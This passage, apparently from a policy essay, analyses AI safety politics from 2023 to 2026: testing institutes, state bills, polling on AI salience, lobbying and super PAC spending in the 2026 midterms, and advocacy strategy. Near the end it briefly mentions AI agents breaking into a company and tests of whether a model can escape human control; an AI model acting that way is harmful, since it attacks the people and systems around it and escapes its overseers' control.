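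The companies' interests also helped. OpenAI defended CAISI to administration officials when its future was in doubt. A company benefits from a government test that can find dangerous flaws but can't block a release, and a single federal tester may be easier to deal with than several rival agencies. Company interests also explain which parts of SB 1047 survived, since the largest developers were already publishing safety plans.

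Staff expertise helped both bodies because few people can test a frontier model, which gives officials a reason to keep the ones they have. It could also count against them, as when Burns lost his post partly because he had gained his expertise at Anthropic.

None of this explains why interest revived in 2026. Mythos prompted the administration's export controls and probably its June order. The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents came shortly before the White House accord and ControlAI's bill. After the Paris summit, Whittlestone had advised people in the field to keep proposals ready in case an AI incident renewed political interest, the kind of opportunity Kingdon called a policy window.

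### Rivalry between great powers

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) argues that the movement had many features of an epistemic community but was sidelined by competition between the two countries. In the United States, early interest under Biden gave way to deregulation and the strategic use of AI. In China, the state supported ethical principles but put ideological conformity and national security first.

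Lutnick's instructions to CAISI in 2025 and Britain's decision to side with the United States in Paris both fit this well. But rivalry also gave Trump's officials a reason to keep a testing body, because a government that fears Chinese AI wants to know what the leading models can do. CAISI's worst months, from April to June 2026, had more to do with a domestic quarrel over Anthropic and a contest between departments than with that rivalry.

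The revival of 2026 limits Kalish's argument but does not refute it. Rivalry did not stop American officials from restricting the country's own leading models once those models looked dangerous. But the officials in charge came from the Treasury, the White House and the security agencies, and they told the government's own expert testers to stop publishing. The concern returned but the experts did not regain their influence, which is consistent with Kalish's account. In Britain, by contrast, a prime minister published his experts' warning and adopted its argument.

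### Inheritance and reinvention

A 2026 policy that resembles one from 2023 may derive from it, or other people may have reached the same answer to the same problem. Staff, text and dates can often show which happened. The British institute remained the same organisation throughout, and SB 53 has the same senator, two of the same sponsors and the same threshold as the vetoed bill that preceded it. The clearest inheritance is the 10^26 threshold, which remained in use after Biden's order was revoked. It passed through the vetoed bill into laws in California and New York, then into a bill in Congress with a Republican co-author.

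The export controls on Mythos look like reinvention. The power resembled the one Alstott had requested, but different officials used a different law, for reasons they could see for themselves.

The White House accord is harder to classify. SB 1047 included outside audits, and Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the accord, had joined the July 2023 promises to the Biden White House. But audits are a standard remedy in finance, so a lawyer who had never heard of SB 1047 might have suggested them. Early drafts would show whether the terms came from the companies, the White House staff or somebody who had kept a proposal ready since 2023.

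## Polls, lobbying and campaign spending: what changed when the public took notice

If Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics is right, the network should have lost some of its advantage once voters began to care about AI. By the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become a public issue. Two rival groups of donors had spent more than $100 million on the campaigns, and towns in ten states were voting on whether to restrict data centres, which house the computers AI runs on.

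### How much voters cared

Pollsters measure both concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about AI, and salience, which is how high they rank it among the country's problems. Culpepper's argument depends on salience, because a politician has little to fear from voters who dislike AI but vote on other issues.

The public paid very little attention to AI safety while governments were making the policies of 2023 and 2024. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tracked internet searches and found no lasting rise in interest after the pause letter, the extinction statement or the Bletchley summit. Gallup provides a better measure for 2026. Every month it asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, and it publishes the answers in *Most Important Problem* and in longer reports such as Gallup (2026).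 The table shows these results alongside answers to questions about AI alone, from Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*; Bull (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*; and two reports on exit polls, The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

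| Date | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to August 2025 | Searches for "AI regulation" | Near zero until the press covered suicides linked to chatbots | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Ranking of problems in five countries | AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| January to July 2026 | Most important problem | Technology under 0.5%, except 1% in April | Gallup |
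| August and September 2026 | Most important problem | Technology 1% | Gallup |
| September 2025 | Keep AI safety rules, even if development slows? | 80% yes | Gold |
| October 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | Bull |
| November 2026 | Weight of AI and data centres in the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major | The Free Press Journal |
| November 2026 | Will AI harm or help society more? | Two thirds harm | NDTV Profit |

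The 56% and the 1% can both be accurate. A voter who goes through a list of ten issues can call six of them major, whereas Gallup's respondents have to think of the subject themselves. They may name more than one problem, but in a sample of 1,200 adults only about a dozen named technology. Gallup's figure may also understate worry about AI, because people who fear for their jobs or blame data centres for their electricity bills are probably counted under unemployment or the cost of living. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers now worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

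On election day, most of the roughly 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Many voters would now weigh AI when reminded of it, which is a big change from 2023, but AI still mattered far less to voters than the issues that usually decide elections.

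### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies were lobbying before voters took notice of AI. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. The watchdog group Issue One later put the combined direct lobbying of OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia at $50.9 million, according to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Only part of that sum concerns AI, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, advertising and competition.

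Campaign money came later and grew faster. In August 2025 technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). The network supports a single, light set of federal rules in place of state laws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that it had more than $100 million in initial backing. A few months later two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules.

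The figures below come from HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and NDTV Profit.

| Date | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Claimed $125 million raised; its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million | Just founded |
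| June 2026 | Filing showed $31.5 million in hand, after $20 million had gone to its two affiliates | Claimed $80 million raised |
| After the election | At least $54 million spent | Claimed more than $63 million spent |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The most reliable figures here come from Leading the Future's filings. Public First raises money through a non-profit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, and reporters disagree about how much came from Anthropic. A person familiar with the matter told Axios in June that the company had given $20 million and nothing since, which would be a quarter of the total. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at half. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for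 AI PAC spending*, adds that Anthropic's $20 million could legally pay only for education and public awareness. If so, the election advertising was paid for by other donors whom the public cannot identify.

If the figures are taken at face value, the side that wanted regulation outspent the side that didn't. Public First spent more on one election than Open Philanthropy gave to RAND, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety combined in 2023. Both sums are small compared with the $445 million Elon Musk put into the midterms, or the $166 million from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC.

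### What the money bought

The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

The victory also hurt Leading the Future. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has an interest in saying so, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, which would mean they made him better known. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from the company's employees, and the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. An open letter by AI company employees in July was another sign of concern inside the industry.

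Neither network can claim much influence on the general election. According to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS, the two spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the autumn. Leading the Future's high success rate mostly reflects its choice of safe seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* points out that the network's riskier candidates tended to lose, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose.

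The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, collected more than 175 of the industry committees' advertisements. Most did not discuss AI, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). A candidate who wins on immigration with a technology investor's money knows who funded him, but his win does not show what voters think of AI.

Public First's successes matter more for the history of the 2023 network. Scott Wiener won the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, is giving up. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Wiener was already a prominent state senator, so he might have won without the money.

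### Data centres and the Democratic victory

The Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. By one count, voters also approved 40 of the 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

The polls don't support Yao's view. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit poll that the vote was a referendum on Trump, in which people who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. About four in ten respondents to the AP Voter Poll said they were voting to express opposition to Trump. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and would have reason to emphasise AI, ranks it fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. That is his own judgement, but it fits the exit polls better than Yao's.

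Many people cared about data centres, but a vote against one may not have been a vote about AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in August, found that 65% opposed having one in their community, and asked them to explain why in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its makers at 13%, and utility bills at 10%. Most of these objections would apply equally to a large factory.

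CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found a stronger link. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. The two findings are compatible, because dislike of AI may make people readier to object to a building even if they give water and noise as their reasons. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, that the buildings stood for people's fear of being replaced by AI. His organisation campaigns on AI and benefits from that interpretation.

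The Talking Points Memo analysis also found that opponents of data centres leaned towards Democratic candidates even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes, or people who already liked a Democrat may have adopted her position, since many Democrats had been campaigning against data centres for months. Just over half of Republicans opposed a local data centre, yet most self-identified Republicans still voted for Republicans. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centres and stopped new state permits for them, but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on building them.

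A researcher could separate the effect of the data centre issue from the national swing by comparing Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who did not. Until someone does, it is reasonable to conclude that the issue helped some Democrats in a year when Democrats were winning anyway. There is even less evidence that fear of catastrophe changed votes, because none of these polls asked about it.

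### Insiders against campaigners

The network's members disagree about whether this attention helps them. For years many avoided publicity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that they worked through researchers, executives and friendly officials because they feared public excitement would set off a race to build superintelligent AI. They had some grounds for this fear, as Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of such AI partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

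Events in 2023 favour the insider approach. Britain set up a testing body and Biden ordered companies to report on their models while almost nobody was searching online for "AI regulation". But access to officials helps companies too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, reports that of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

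The author wants advocates to get more access to policymakers and use it for repeated, serious conversations about catastrophic risk instead of writing more papers. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one such conversation. He counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed superhuman AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and about three who would fight for the issue even if it hurt them. He also gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, but this can only describe a recent spurt, because growing from five members to 40 takes three doublings and more than three years have passed. He says that his organisation does this kind of work and that readers should discount his view accordingly.

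He cites a survey of AI safety leaders from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, in which respondents named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. This shows a change of mood in a field that has, by his count, 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It doesn't settle the argument, because leaders who want more private briefings and leaders who want street protests could both have chosen "advocacy". Summit attendees are also not a random sample of the field.

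The British group ControlAI lobbies legislators and pays video makers. Its staff said in 2025 that they had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, and it drafted Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence. Its own YouTube channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, whereas one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. View counts, like the clicks in the Schiffs' experiment with legislators, don't show that anyone changed a vote.

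Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the network's message about extinction can mobilise people. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and extinction came last in every demographic group, while jobs and children came first. They suggest extinction ranks low because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms, and expect the resulting demand for regulation to reduce catastrophic risks too.

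That last step is doubtful, because a law to protect children from chatbots need not include any test for whether a model can escape human control. Their research also predates the events of 2026. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and both concerned the network's original fear. The two views may describe different audiences, since a survey respondent who skips past extinction is in a different position from a senator who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company.

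### Whether money provokes its own opposition

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public and to spend some of the money on safety policy. He warns that if the money flows "too narrowly and visibly", it will rally opponents and might ruin the issue for everyone. Only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive it, and he thinks they share one strategy. As an example, he cites the advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran against Lori Trahan after she and Jay Obernolte drafted a compromise on federal and state rules. Leicht asks what politician would propose a compromise on AI after watching that. He wants many more groups, with different positions and donors.

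The industry's experience with Bores supports this view, because Leading the Future lost two donors over a narrow and visible attack on him. Axios reports that Public First's organisers attributed their surge in donations to anger at the same campaign. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy complains that money on both sides has polarised policymakers.

There are good reasons to doubt that safety money caused the opposition, though. Leading the Future launched before Public First existed, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its main backers, was already fighting SB 1047 in 2024. Industry money also didn't silence candidates for long, though Leicht had feared it would. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that many Democrats ran against the technology companies and won. The advocates who attacked Trahan's draft were betting that a better offer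 would follow, and her November proposal to let stricter state laws stand is roughly what they wanted. The election probably did more than the advertisements to bring that about, but the advocates were right to expect that waiting would help them.

### Allies with their own aims

The network is still part of the debate, and it now has kinds of allies it lacked in 2023. Wiener will be in Congress, and the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff mentioned human extinction in his victory speech. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank have all endorsed a declaration on AI that the Future of Life Institute promotes.

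Leicht observes that the coalition against overriding state laws includes unions, child safety groups and populists, most of whom would never give up those laws in exchange for tests of frontier models. Manny Rutinel, another of Public First's winners, became known for a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems. Hinojosa's moratorium would stop construction in Texas without requiring anyone to test a model, and developers could build in another state. If the new Congress acts on what these voters and members care about most, it could pass a good deal of AI legislation that does little about catastrophic risks.

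Culpepper's theory therefore explains the companies' difficulties better than it explains the network's. Public attention gave politicians a reason to defy the industry, as he would expect. The network gained from the same attention, but people outside it now have a large say in defining the problem.

Gains in Congress will depend on Republicans. Wiblin notes that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means four Republicans if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. In the meantime, he suggests, among other things, putting proper funding for CAISI, the American testing centre, into a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Few voters have a view on that budget, so the people who know what a testing centre needs would have much the same advantage as they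 had in 2023.
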